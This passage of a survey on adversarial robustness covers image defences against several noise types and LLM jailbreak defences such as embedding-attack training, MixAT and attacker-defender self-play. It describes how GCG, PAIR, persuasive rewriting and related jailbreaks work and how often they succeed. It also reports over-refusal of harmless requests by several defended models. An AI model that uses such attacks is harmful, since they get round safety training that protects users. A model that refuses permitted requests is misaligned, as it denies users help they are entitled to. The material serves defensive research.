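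Training against l1 noise alone gives an even clearer example. Maini and colleagues' l1-trained network on CIFAR-10 scored 69.1% against the PGD attack used in its training, but only 7.9% against all their l1 attacks. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 with l1-APGD at the same limit, and it kept about 60% accuracy under much stronger attacks. Conflict between attack types can't explain the first network's failure, because it was trained against only one type. Croce and Hein suspect that the older PGD attack always changed a similar number of pixels, so the network learned to resist only that narrow kind of l1 noise.

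### Training on the two extreme norms

MSD and "max" are slow. In Croce and Hein's tests, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 151 seconds with ordinary l-infinity training, 306 seconds with MSD and 466 seconds with "max". Their alternative, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), took 160 seconds because it runs only one attack on each batch of images, either l1 or l-infinity, and never trains on l2 noise.

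The reason for leaving out l2 is that a linear classifier that resists both l1 and l-infinity noise also resists every mixture of the two. These mixtures fill in the space between the two perturbation sets. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits, the largest l2 perturbation set that fits inside the union of the two sets has a radius of about 0.22. Including the mixtures raises this to about 0.6, above the 0.5 that defenders usually want.

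The argument is exact only for linear classifiers, but the experiments support it. Croce and Hein found that l2 perturbations were almost never the most damaging of the three during "max" and MSD training. In an earlier test by Maini and colleagues, removing l2 noise from MSD training on MNIST lowered accuracy against l2 PGD by only 2%.

When fine-tuning an existing network, E-AT chooses the attack for each batch with probability

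$$\Pr(p)=\frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1+\text{err}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\},$$

where $\text{err}_p$ is the network's recent training error under that attack. If the network gets 50% of images wrong under l1 noise and 75% wrong under l-infinity noise, 40% of batches will use l1 and 60% will use l-infinity. Wang and colleagues later used a bandit algorithm to choose among 21 attack types.

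E-AT's main strength is the speed of this fine-tuning. Croce and Hein started with a ResNet-18 trained on l-infinity noise, whose union accuracy was 7.7% because it had little resistance to l1 noise. Three more passes through the data raised its union accuracy to 42.2%. For a much larger network trained with extra data, union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while accuracy under l-infinity noise fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, with limits of 4/255, 2 and 255 for l-infinity, l2 and l1, a single pass raised the union accuracy of one ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%.

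The starting point mattered too. After three passes of E-AT, a ResNet-18 that started with no defence reached a union accuracy of 29.8%, compared with 41.2% for one that already resisted l-infinity noise. After fifteen passes, the figures were 40.0% and 43.2%, so much of the original gap may have come from the short training time.

On MNIST, E-AT from scratch averaged 50.6%, with large differences between runs. Five passes of fine-tuning raised a network that already resisted l2 noise from 0.0% on the union to an average of 56.2%. Croce and Hein used slightly larger training limits for the fine-tuning, so the starting point may not account for the whole gain over training from scratch.

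### RAMP and single-step training

*RAMP*, by Jiang and Singh, starts from a weakness in this kind of fine-tuning. When a network that resists l-infinity noise trains on l1 noise, it quickly loses much of its l-infinity robustness. *RAMP* tries to preserve it with the loss

$$L=L_{\max}+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term is the loss on the worse of the l1 and l-infinity attacks. The second, the logit pairing term, applies to images the network still labels correctly under l-infinity noise. It penalises the network for giving different class probabilities when l1 noise alters those images. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

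When training from scratch, *RAMP* also uses what a network can learn from clean (unaltered) images. In each pass, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, then compares the two updates layer by layer. If a layer's updates point in broadly similar directions, it blends part of the clean update into the attacked one. Otherwise, it discards the clean update. With l-infinity training alone, this raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%.

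*Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022) took the opposite approach and minimised the computation needed for the training attack. Its method, NCAT, uses one attack step per batch and alternates between l1 and l-infinity noise. Single-step training usually fails because the network learns to mask its gradients. To prevent this, NCAT raises the l1 limit gradually from 0 to 12 and penalises large differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

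The table compares these methods for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. NCAT+ is the more robust of two NCAT versions. The specialist trained only on l-infinity noise. All figures are in per cent:

| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity specialist | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Avg | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
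| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| NCAT+ | 77.5 | 46.1 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 43.7 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Max | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| *RAMP* | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

Croce and Hein tested every method in the table with two versions of APGD, except NCAT+ and *RAMP*, whose developers used the slightly stronger full AutoAttack suite. The top four union scores are within one point of each other, and repeated runs of the same method vary by about as much, so the order of those four means little.

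NCAT's result is some evidence against the argument about short-sighted attacks. Sriramanan and colleagues used one attack step, compared with fifty for Maini and colleagues, and reached almost the same union accuracy, though clean accuracy was lower. A more thorough search of the union seems to add little on CIFAR-10 once training avoids gradient masking.

There is also little room for improvement on this network. Accuracy under l-infinity noise is the main constraint, and the specialist reaches only 48.1%, 3.5 points above *RAMP*'s union accuracy. The gap is wider for large networks. *RAMP* fine-tuned the same large network as Croce and Hein to a union accuracy of 53.3%, against 51.6% for its own run of E-AT, but the original network had 65.6% accuracy under l-infinity noise. Fine-tuning is much shorter than full training, so it's unclear how much of that 12-point gap a longer run would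 close.

The choice of limits can matter more than the choice of method. When Jiang and Singh raised the l2 limit from 0.5 to 1.5, the union accuracy of E-AT trained from scratch dropped to 25.5%, while "max" scored 35.6% and *RAMP* 37.1%. The geometry behind E-AT predicts this, because it gives protection only up to an l2 size of about 0.6. All three did much better with the original l2 limit and an l-infinity limit of 2/255: 55.4% for E-AT, 56.4% for "max" and 59.1% for *RAMP*.

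*RAMP*'s lead on ImageNet may also be smaller than it appears. *RAMP* reports 29.1% for one fine-tuned transformer network, against 23.4% for E-AT, a lead of 5.7 points. Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% for E-AT on the same type of network with the same limits, which would cut the lead to 2.4 points.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods change the network or add penalties on its weights. Instead of making one set of weights handle every attack, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks taken from a curve through the space of possible weights, and a router controls how they are used for each image. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 39.65% and 35.84%. These scores can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 scores, because the tasks are harder or the images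 and limits are different.

In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) address the gap between training and test performance. This is a sensible target, since Tramèr and Boneh's multi-attack networks fitted their attacked CIFAR-10 training images perfectly and failed only on new ones. Jin, Yi and colleagues derive a bound on a network's error under attack that depends partly on how strongly its weights are correlated, then add a penalty that reduces this correlation. The penalty can be combined with existing forms of adversarial training.

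*Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with MSD, E-AT and *RAMP*, but it defines union robustness as the average of the accuracies under l-infinity and l2 attacks, so its figures are not comparable with the union accuracies above.

Even a network trained against every attack type in the union can still be more robust to some types than to others. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranked 30 defences by their accuracy across a range of attack strengths. One network trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity noise together ranked near the top under l1 attacks but only 15th under l-infinity attacks. Many of its competitors had trained specifically against l-infinity noise, so a lower rank there was to be expected. The paper also found that the order of defences can change with attack strength, which a comparison at one fixed set of limits would miss.

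## The view that one broad kind of training can cover unseen attacks

MSD, E-AT and RAMP protect against kinds of noise that the defender has to specify in advance. Defenders can't anticipate every attack, so some researchers have looked for a single kind of training broad enough to cover the ones they miss. Claims about such training are easy to overstate, because a supposedly new test attack may closely resemble the training attack, and a language model can resist unfamiliar attacks simply by refusing more requests.

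### Limiting how different an image looks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aimed to train a classifier against every change that a person wouldn't notice. No formula captures human perception exactly, so they used LPIPS, which measures the distance between a network's internal activations for two images, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. When they asked people online to judge seven kinds of perturbation, LPIPS correlated well with the answers.

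Perceptual adversarial training uses the ordinary min-max objective with a limit on this distance, $d(x,x')$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The set of images within this limit is awkward to search, because there is no simple way to project an image back inside it. One of their attacks therefore replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises

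$$m(x')-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $m$ is the score of the most likely wrong class minus the score of the right one. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 10. An image with a margin of 2.0 at distance 0.6 is worth 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the attack prefers an image with a margin of 1.5 inside the limit. It adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds a damaging image that the limit allows. Training uses a faster version of the same attack.

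Laidlaw and colleagues tested their network on 100 classes of ImageNet against five attack types it had not been trained on: l-infinity noise, l2 noise, spatial warping, recolouring and JPEG-based changes. Its union accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on l2 noise and 0.5% for one trained on l-infinity noise.

It is debatable how unforeseen these attacks were. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the perceptual attack was stronger than any of the five and that its perturbation set contains a large part of theirs. The result is therefore useful for showing that one large set can replace a list of smaller ones, but it is much weaker evidence that robustness extends to perturbations outside the set used in training. Patches can be plainly visible without changing what a picture shows, so they fall outside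 the perceptual limit.

The network was also weak within that limit. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty-based attack cut the accuracy of even the most robust classifier in their study to 2.4% using imperceptible changes. The perceptual models on the MultiRobustBench leaderboard later showed a similar weakness to strong elastic warping.

### Keeping internal features steady

Dai and colleagues approached the problem through the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before its last layer assigns a label. An attack that can't change these numbers much can't easily change the label, whatever it does to the pixels.

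They give "unforeseen" a narrow meaning. The defender trains on a source set $S$, and the attacker uses a larger target set $T$ that contains all of $S$. Rotation alone wouldn't qualify for a defender who trained on noise, but a free choice between noise and rotation would. Writing $h$ for the part of the network that computes the features, they define its variation over any perturbation set $N$ as

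$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{u,v\,\in\,N(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big],$$

the average, over images, of the largest gap between the features of two altered copies. They then prove that

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the average worst-case losses on the two sets, $\rho$ limits how fast the loss changes with the network's output, and $\sigma$ limits how fast the output changes with the features. If $\rho\sigma$ is 3 and the variation over $T$ is 0.5, moving from $S$ to $T$ can raise the average worst-case loss by at most 1.5. The proof is short. The worst image in $T$ and any image in $S$ are both members of $T$, so their features can't be further apart than the largest gap in $T$.

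The defender doesn't know $T$ and can't measure its variation. Variation regularisation therefore penalises variation over $S$ during adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\max_{u,v\,\in\,S(x)}\|h(u)-h(v)\|_2\Big].$$

This helps only if features that are steady under the source attack also tend to be steady under the target attack. Dai and colleagues express this link through an "expansion function", which bounds how much features vary under the target attack in terms of how much they vary under the source attack. For a target attack unlike anything in $S$, the bound may be too loose to be useful. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good accuracy, since a network that ignored the image would have no gap.

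On CIFAR-10, with training on l2 noise, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised union accuracy from 0.33% to 9.25% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.49% to 85.75%. This is a fairer test of transfer than the perceptual one, since l2 noise covers little of what spatial or colour attacks do. However, 9.25% is still slightly below chance for ten classes. Dai and colleagues got better results by adding the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, which already uses a broad perturbation set. There they report a 21% improvement against LPIPS-based attacks.

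### Attacking embeddings instead of words

Text poses a different difficulty because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token by a small amount. R2D2, the earlier defence that trains on GCG suffixes, has to search through a huge number of possible token sequences, so each training attack takes a lot of computation.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first turns tokens into. The attack can move each token's embedding by up to $\varepsilon$. It can use gradients directly, so it works much like PGD on an image. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so a user usually couldn't type the attack. The researchers hope that a model that resists these altered embeddings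 will also resist real attacks.

Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$. The attack finds the change $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply most likely, and training then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The part in the first brackets makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The last part trains on $D_u$, a set of ordinary conversations, because a model trained without them may learn to refuse everything. A second version, C-AdvIPO, needs no ordinary conversations and instead discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

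For each attacked prompt, R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes, which compute gradients. The embedding attack needs ten of each, or about 128 times fewer passes in total. Xhonneux and colleagues put the reduction over a whole training run at a factor of at least 299.

They trained four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests. The attacks were GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm; and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising a request in response to the target's replies. All three differ in kind from the training attack because none of them alters embeddings. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after embedding training and on 40% after R2D2. Phi-3-mini resisted every attack after C-AdvIPO, but PAIR still had a high success rate against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B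 after the main version of embedding training. Fine-tuning one model on the same data without attacks gave no robustness, so the robustness came from the embedding attack.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under the embedding attack and under GCG. That correlation and its p-value of 0.0075 imply a sample of only four, so the result is weak evidence for using one attack as a proxy for the other.

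The protection depended partly on how the training requests were written. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that both their models and R2D2 would refuse a request, harmful or harmless, in the grammatical style of the training data but accept the same request in another style. This suggests that the models, though meant to handle unfamiliar inputs, had partly learned to recognise the dataset.

*MIXAT* later retested the released Zephyr-7B model with embedding training, using six jailbreak methods and plain harmful requests, and found larger gaps. GCG succeeded on 5% of requests, but persuasive rewriting succeeded on 40% and PAIR on 42.5%. At least one attempt succeeded on 70% of requests. Generating the attacks afresh gave 40% and 55% instead of 70%, so the exact figure is uncertain. The model answered 97.5% of 40 simple harmless questions but only 50.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so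 some of its robustness probably came from refusing too much.

### Adding rewritten requests

The obvious remedy for a weakness to rewriting is to train on rewritten requests too. Mixed adversarial training, or MixAT, does this by applying the embedding attack on top of them. If $R(x)$ is the set of persuasive rewrites of a request $x$, the perturbation set is

$$\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

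The embedding attack starts from a rewritten request in half of the training batches and from the plain request in the other half. Rewriting moves the request a long way through the space of possible inputs, and the embedding attack then explores the area around the rewritten version.

The results on Zephyr-7B show what each ingredient contributes. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered, all in per cent:

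| Training | Persuasive rewriting | PAIR | GCG | At least one | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Embedding attack only | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Rewritten requests only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

Training on either ingredient alone left the model vulnerable to the attacks that the other one stopped. Training on both removed most of the weakness, even when the two never appeared in the same request. Combining them in the same request gave a smaller further gain, a difference of three out of only 40 test requests in the "at least one" column.

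*MIXAT* summarises its results as an At Least One Attack Success Rate below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. The full results for six models are less uniform:

| Model | At least one: embedding only | At least one: MixAT | Harmless answered: undefended | Harmless answered: MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 70.0 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 55.2 |
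| Llama3-8B | 82.5 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 82.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 47.2 |

MixAT missed the 20% mark on Llama3-8B, and missed it by a wide margin on Mistral-7B. One earlier defence, a released Llama3-8B model trained with latent adversarial training, also did better than 50%. This training alters a model's internal activations instead of its embeddings. At least one attack worked on 40% of requests to that model, compared with 25% for MixAT on the same base model. But the earlier model answered 63.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, while MixAT answered only 40%. Which is preferable depends on what the model is for.

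The main drawback is that the models refuse harmless requests. Five of the six MixAT models refused at least four in ten, although their scores on exams such as MMLU barely changed. But the robustness may not require so many refusals. Three training runs on Zephyr-7B, identical except for the random seed, all had an At Least One rate of 12.5%, while the share of harmless requests they answered ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%. The researchers don't yet know what caused the difference.

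The test attacks also varied in how much they differed from the training attacks. MixAT trains on rewrites that draw on 40 persuasion strategies, and the persuasive-rewriting test uses the same family of strategies, so that test isn't an unforeseen attack. PAIR and the related TAP are new to the model, but they too have a language model rewrite the request. GCG's optimised strings are less like the rewritten text, and they caused most of the remaining failures, with success rates of 22.5% on Llama3-8B and 40% on Mistral-7B. None of the attacks spread a request over several turns of conversation, as ActorBreaker does.

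Training on the missing attack still helped. When the researchers put GCG suffixes into a tenth of the training prompts, the At Least One rate fell from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 15% on Llama3-8B. If the original training had covered unseen attacks, adding one of them should have made little difference. Preparing all the attacks in advance, using the undefended model, raised the rates to 25% on Zephyr-7B and 55% on Llama3-8B.

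Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost an estimated $11, compared with $20 for embedding training alone and $192 for R2D2. MixAT costs less than embedding training because it runs for 300 steps instead of 760. Training the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, cost about $53. Adding GCG raised the cost for Zephyr-7B to about $80, which is why the standard recipe leaves it out.

### From short suffixes to long ones

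A more modest hope is that training on a weak version of an attack protects against a stronger version of it. Longer GCG suffixes are more powerful but take more time and memory to generate. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a defender can train on much shorter suffixes than an attacker will use.

Their proof concerns a simplified setting. A one-layer transformer with a linear form of attention sees $N$ worked examples, each with $d$ features and a numerical answer, and has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and may shift the features of each by a limited amount. If the defender trains with $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and the attacker later uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the error under attack is at most

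$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The last fraction is the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, so the bound stays the same as long as this ratio does. For example, the ratio is 5/10 for a training length of 10 and an attack length of 25, and it is the same, 10/20, for a training length of 20 and an attack length of 100. Doubling the training length therefore compensates for an attack four times as long, and a training length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough for attacks of length $M$.

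The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and it applies to training on a simplified loss that is never smaller than the true one. It also assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original prompt. Predicting numbers is very different from refusing a harmful request, so evidence that the view holds for real language models has to come from experiments.

Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. On every model, GCG's success rate rose with the ratio of the square root of the attack suffix length to the training suffix length, with correlations above 0.7. Training at 20 tokens reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. On Vicuna-7B, training at 20 tokens took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours at 50 tokens.

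The pattern was less consistent for other ways of generating suffixes. For BEAST and GCQ, which were not used in training, the correlation was clear on some models but not on Llama-3-8B, where it was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. Two other methods rarely succeeded after training, which left little variation for the ratio to explain.

Attacks that don't use suffixes test whether training on suffixes protects against other kinds of attack. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate of DeepInception fell from 76% to zero once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites requests, fell from 84% to 42% at that length but rose to 55% with 50-token training suffixes. Longer suffixes evidently don't teach a model much about rewritten requests. Fu and colleagues checked usefulness by comparing the trained models' replies to ordinary instructions with those of an older model,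 which is a weak test of whether the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Refusal from thirty examples

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, use much less training and run no attack against the model as it learns. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. It multiplies the output $o$ of each selected head by a positive number:

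$$\hat o=\alpha\,o,\qquad \alpha=\exp\!\Big[\lambda\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\tilde q^{\top}w}{\sqrt{d_h}}+b\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde q$ is a rescaled version of the head's query, a list of $d_h$ numbers that determines what the head attends to, while $w$ and $b$ are learned. With the chosen value of $\lambda$, the multiplier lies between 0.2 and 5, so the method can weaken or strengthen a head's output but can't change its direction. Training selects 20% of the heads and learns their multipliers together. It makes refusals more likely on harmful prompts and keeps the model's original replies likely on harmless ones.

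Obidov and colleagues trained five models on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, then tested each on 2,115 harmful prompts covering nine attack families. To measure transfer, they drew the harmful training prompts from one family at a time. The averages over the five models, in per cent, were:

| Harmful prompts used in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
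| None (undefended) | 71.2 | 8.6 |
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| GCG suffixes | 97.2 | 11.4 |

The plain requests contained no jailbreak, so the other eight families were new to those models. Refusals of harmless requests rose by less than three percentage points, so a tendency to refuse everything can't explain the result. By contrast, when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on 30 examples from three families, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks but helped with only 24.6% of harmless requests. With AttentionSwitch and the same data, they helped with 97.7% of harmless requests.

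The undefended models already rejected between 43% and 87% of the attacks, so the improvement is smaller than the final figures suggest. Six of the nine families use gradients to optimise strings of tokens, as GCG does, so most of the test closely resembles the attack used in training. PAIR is less similar to GCG, but the models trained only on GCG rejected 92.3% of PAIR prompts, compared with an average of 48.9% for the undefended models, so a good deal of the robustness did carry over.

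Obidov and colleagues tested adaptive attacks by optimising GCG suffixes directly against the defended models and letting PAIR revise its prompts in response to those models' replies. The defended models had an average rejection rate of 85.2%, compared with 59.2% for the undefended models under the same two attacks. Against models trained on plain requests, the ordinary versions of GCG and PAIR succeeded about 5% of the time, and the adaptive versions about 15%. DeepSeek-7B did worst, rejecting 71.5% of adaptive GCG prompts and 72.3% of adaptive PAIR prompts, so an attacker who tried both would have succeeded on at least 28.5% of requests to that model.

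## The view that defences must keep changing as attacks do

Models trained with MixAT became more robust when the researchers added GCG, an attack the original training left out. A defender could likewise train a released model on each new attack as it is discovered. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that defences should include a way to make such updates. They think it unlikely that a single model can resist every current and future attack type, so they would judge a defence partly by how well it recovers from a successful attack.

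They object that the usual definition of robustness does not cover what happens after an attack succeeds, so a defender whose defence fails can only start again with another. But a social media company whose filter misses a new kind of disguised post has reason to care whether the same disguise still works a month later.

### Adversarial resilience

Dai and colleagues borrow the term "resilience" from computer security, where it means the ability to recover from disruption. They treat the attacker's collection of attack types as a set that grows over time. Suppose a new type joins it at time $t'$. A defence has adversarial resilience if it meets four conditions:

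- Known attacks: the model's error on the attack types from before $t'$ is at most $\delta_k$.
- New attacks: when the new type arrives, the error on the enlarged set is at most $\delta_u$, which may be higher than $\delta_k$.
- Recovery: within a short time $\Delta t$, an updated model brings the error on the enlarged set down to $\delta_k$.
- Clean accuracy: the error on unaltered inputs never exceeds $\delta_c$.

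For example, a company might set $\delta_k$ at 40%, $\delta_u$ at 70%, $\delta_c$ at 15% and $\Delta t$ at one day. If a new attack raises the error from 35% to 65% and an update brings it down to 38% by the next morning, the defence passes, as long as clean error stays below 15%. If the new attack raises the error to 90%, the defence fails however fast the update arrives. These limits determine how strict the definition is, and a $\delta_u$ close to 100% would make the second condition meaningless.

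Recovery is difficult because the defender may see only the altered inputs that attackers send, not the method used to make them. These inputs come without correct labels or clean originals, and most adversarial training needs one or the other. There may also be few of them, and adversarial training usually needs many examples. Attackers who know that the model learns from incoming data can send inputs designed to corrupt it, which is called poisoning. A model that learns to resist a new attack may also forget how to resist old ones. Dai and colleagues leave open what a defender would have to assume for resilience to be achievable.

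They therefore propose a simpler problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender finds out what the new perturbation set is. The defender can learn this from researchers who publish an attack or from a company security team that discovers one. It can then generate attacks on its own labelled training images, so it no longer needs to label incoming data or train on inputs that an attacker might have poisoned. It still has to update quickly and avoid forgetting how to resist earlier attacks.

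Continual adaptive robustness, the simpler problem, also starts the recovery period later, when the defender learns of the new attack rather than when the attacker gets it, as in adversarial resilience. Until then, only the looser limit $\delta_u$ applies, so a defender could satisfy this definition while attackers exploited an undiscovered weakness for a year.

### Regularised continual robust training

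The first method designed for continual adaptive robustness came from Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The defender trains a model against the attack types known at release, then fine-tunes it briefly whenever a new type appears. At both stages, the method adds a penalty to the usual adversarial loss:

$$R(h)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2 .$$

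Here $h(x)$ is the list of class scores the network computes before it converts them to probabilities, $S(x_i)$ is the perturbation set of the attack used in training, and $m$ is the number of images. The penalty is high if an attack can move these scores far from their values on the clean image. Variation regularisation is similar but compares two altered copies of the image with each other.

A theorem explains why this should limit forgetting. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be a network's average losses under two attacks, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the average of the furthest that each attack can move the scores. Then, with high probability,

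$$L_1-L_2\le M(d_1+d_2)+D,$$

where $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and $D$ allows for measuring the distances on a finite sample of images. If $M$ is 1 and the distances are 0.4 and 0.7, the losses can differ by at most 1.1 plus $D$. The reasoning is short: each attacked image has scores within a certain distance of the clean image's scores, so the two attacked images can't be further apart than the sum of those distances. A network that does well on the new attack therefore can't do much worse on the old one, provided both distances stay small. Unlike the earlier theorem about variation, this one doesn't require one perturbation set to contain the other.

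The guarantee is looser in practice because fine-tuning on the new attack alone penalises only that attack's distance, so the other could grow. The theorem also needs a loss that has an upper limit and changes smoothly with the scores. The usual training loss has no upper limit, and accuracy changes abruptly when a different class gets the top score, so the theorem mainly serves to motivate the penalty, not to guarantee accuracy.

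Dai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a sequence of four attacks: l2 noise, the spatial attack StAdv, l-infinity noise and the colour attack ReColor. The table shows what happened when each update used only the newest attack. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Newest attack in training | l2, no penalty | l2, penalty | StAdv, no penalty | StAdv, penalty | Union of all four, no penalty | Union of all four, penalty |
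|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 2.1 | 48.2 | 1.2 | 31.3 |
| StAdv | 45.5 | 62.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 | 5.9 | 21.1 |
| l-infinity | 70.5 | 69.2 | 11.2 | 47.3 | 7.7 | 36.6 |
| ReColor | 66.5 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 25.8 | 2.5 | 19.2 |

Without the penalty, the network learned to resist StAdv and then lost nearly all of that resistance over the next two updates. The penalty slowed this decline, but accuracy under StAdv still fell from 61.5% to 25.8%.

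Continuing to train on old attacks worked better. When the researchers adapted Croce and Hein's fine-tuning method, which samples among the known attacks, the final union accuracy was 29.4% without the penalty and 34.9% with it. The last update took 2.34 hours without the penalty and 3.35 hours with it. Fine-tuning on whichever known attack was worst for each image reached 36.0%, but the last update took 8.45 hours.

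Training from scratch on all four attacks with the "max" strategy took 61 hours and gave a union accuracy of 37.4%. The whole regularised sequence took 27 hours, including 17 for the original model. Training from scratch with a random attack for each batch was faster, taking 13 hours and reaching 30.8%. The regularised sequence saves time after release, when the defender can respond to a new attack in about three hours. On two other image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning, and Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear which approach is best.

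### A game between attacker and defender

Continual training begins only after someone has discovered an attack. For language models, several groups have tried to discover attacks first by training an attacker alongside the defender, so that each responds to the other's progress.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request, and another model judges the answer. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward outputs more likely in each role.

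The idealised version is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big].$$

The attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ produces a prompt $y_A$, the defender's strategy $\pi_D$ produces a reply $y_D$, and $r$ is the judge's score. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt:

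1. Suppose the defender would give an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the score to −1, the lowest possible.
3. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the score at equilibrium is also −1.
4. But the defender could switch to refusing everything, which never scores below 0. It could therefore do better by changing strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

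The proof assumes that refusals count as safe and that the attacker can send any prompt. "Safe" here means rated safe by the judge, so the theorem does not rule out harmful replies that the judge misses.

### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Training can fail to reach an equilibrium even in very simple games. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If they start at (1, 0) and both take gradient steps of size 0.1, they move to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). They keep circling the equilibrium and slowly drift away from it.

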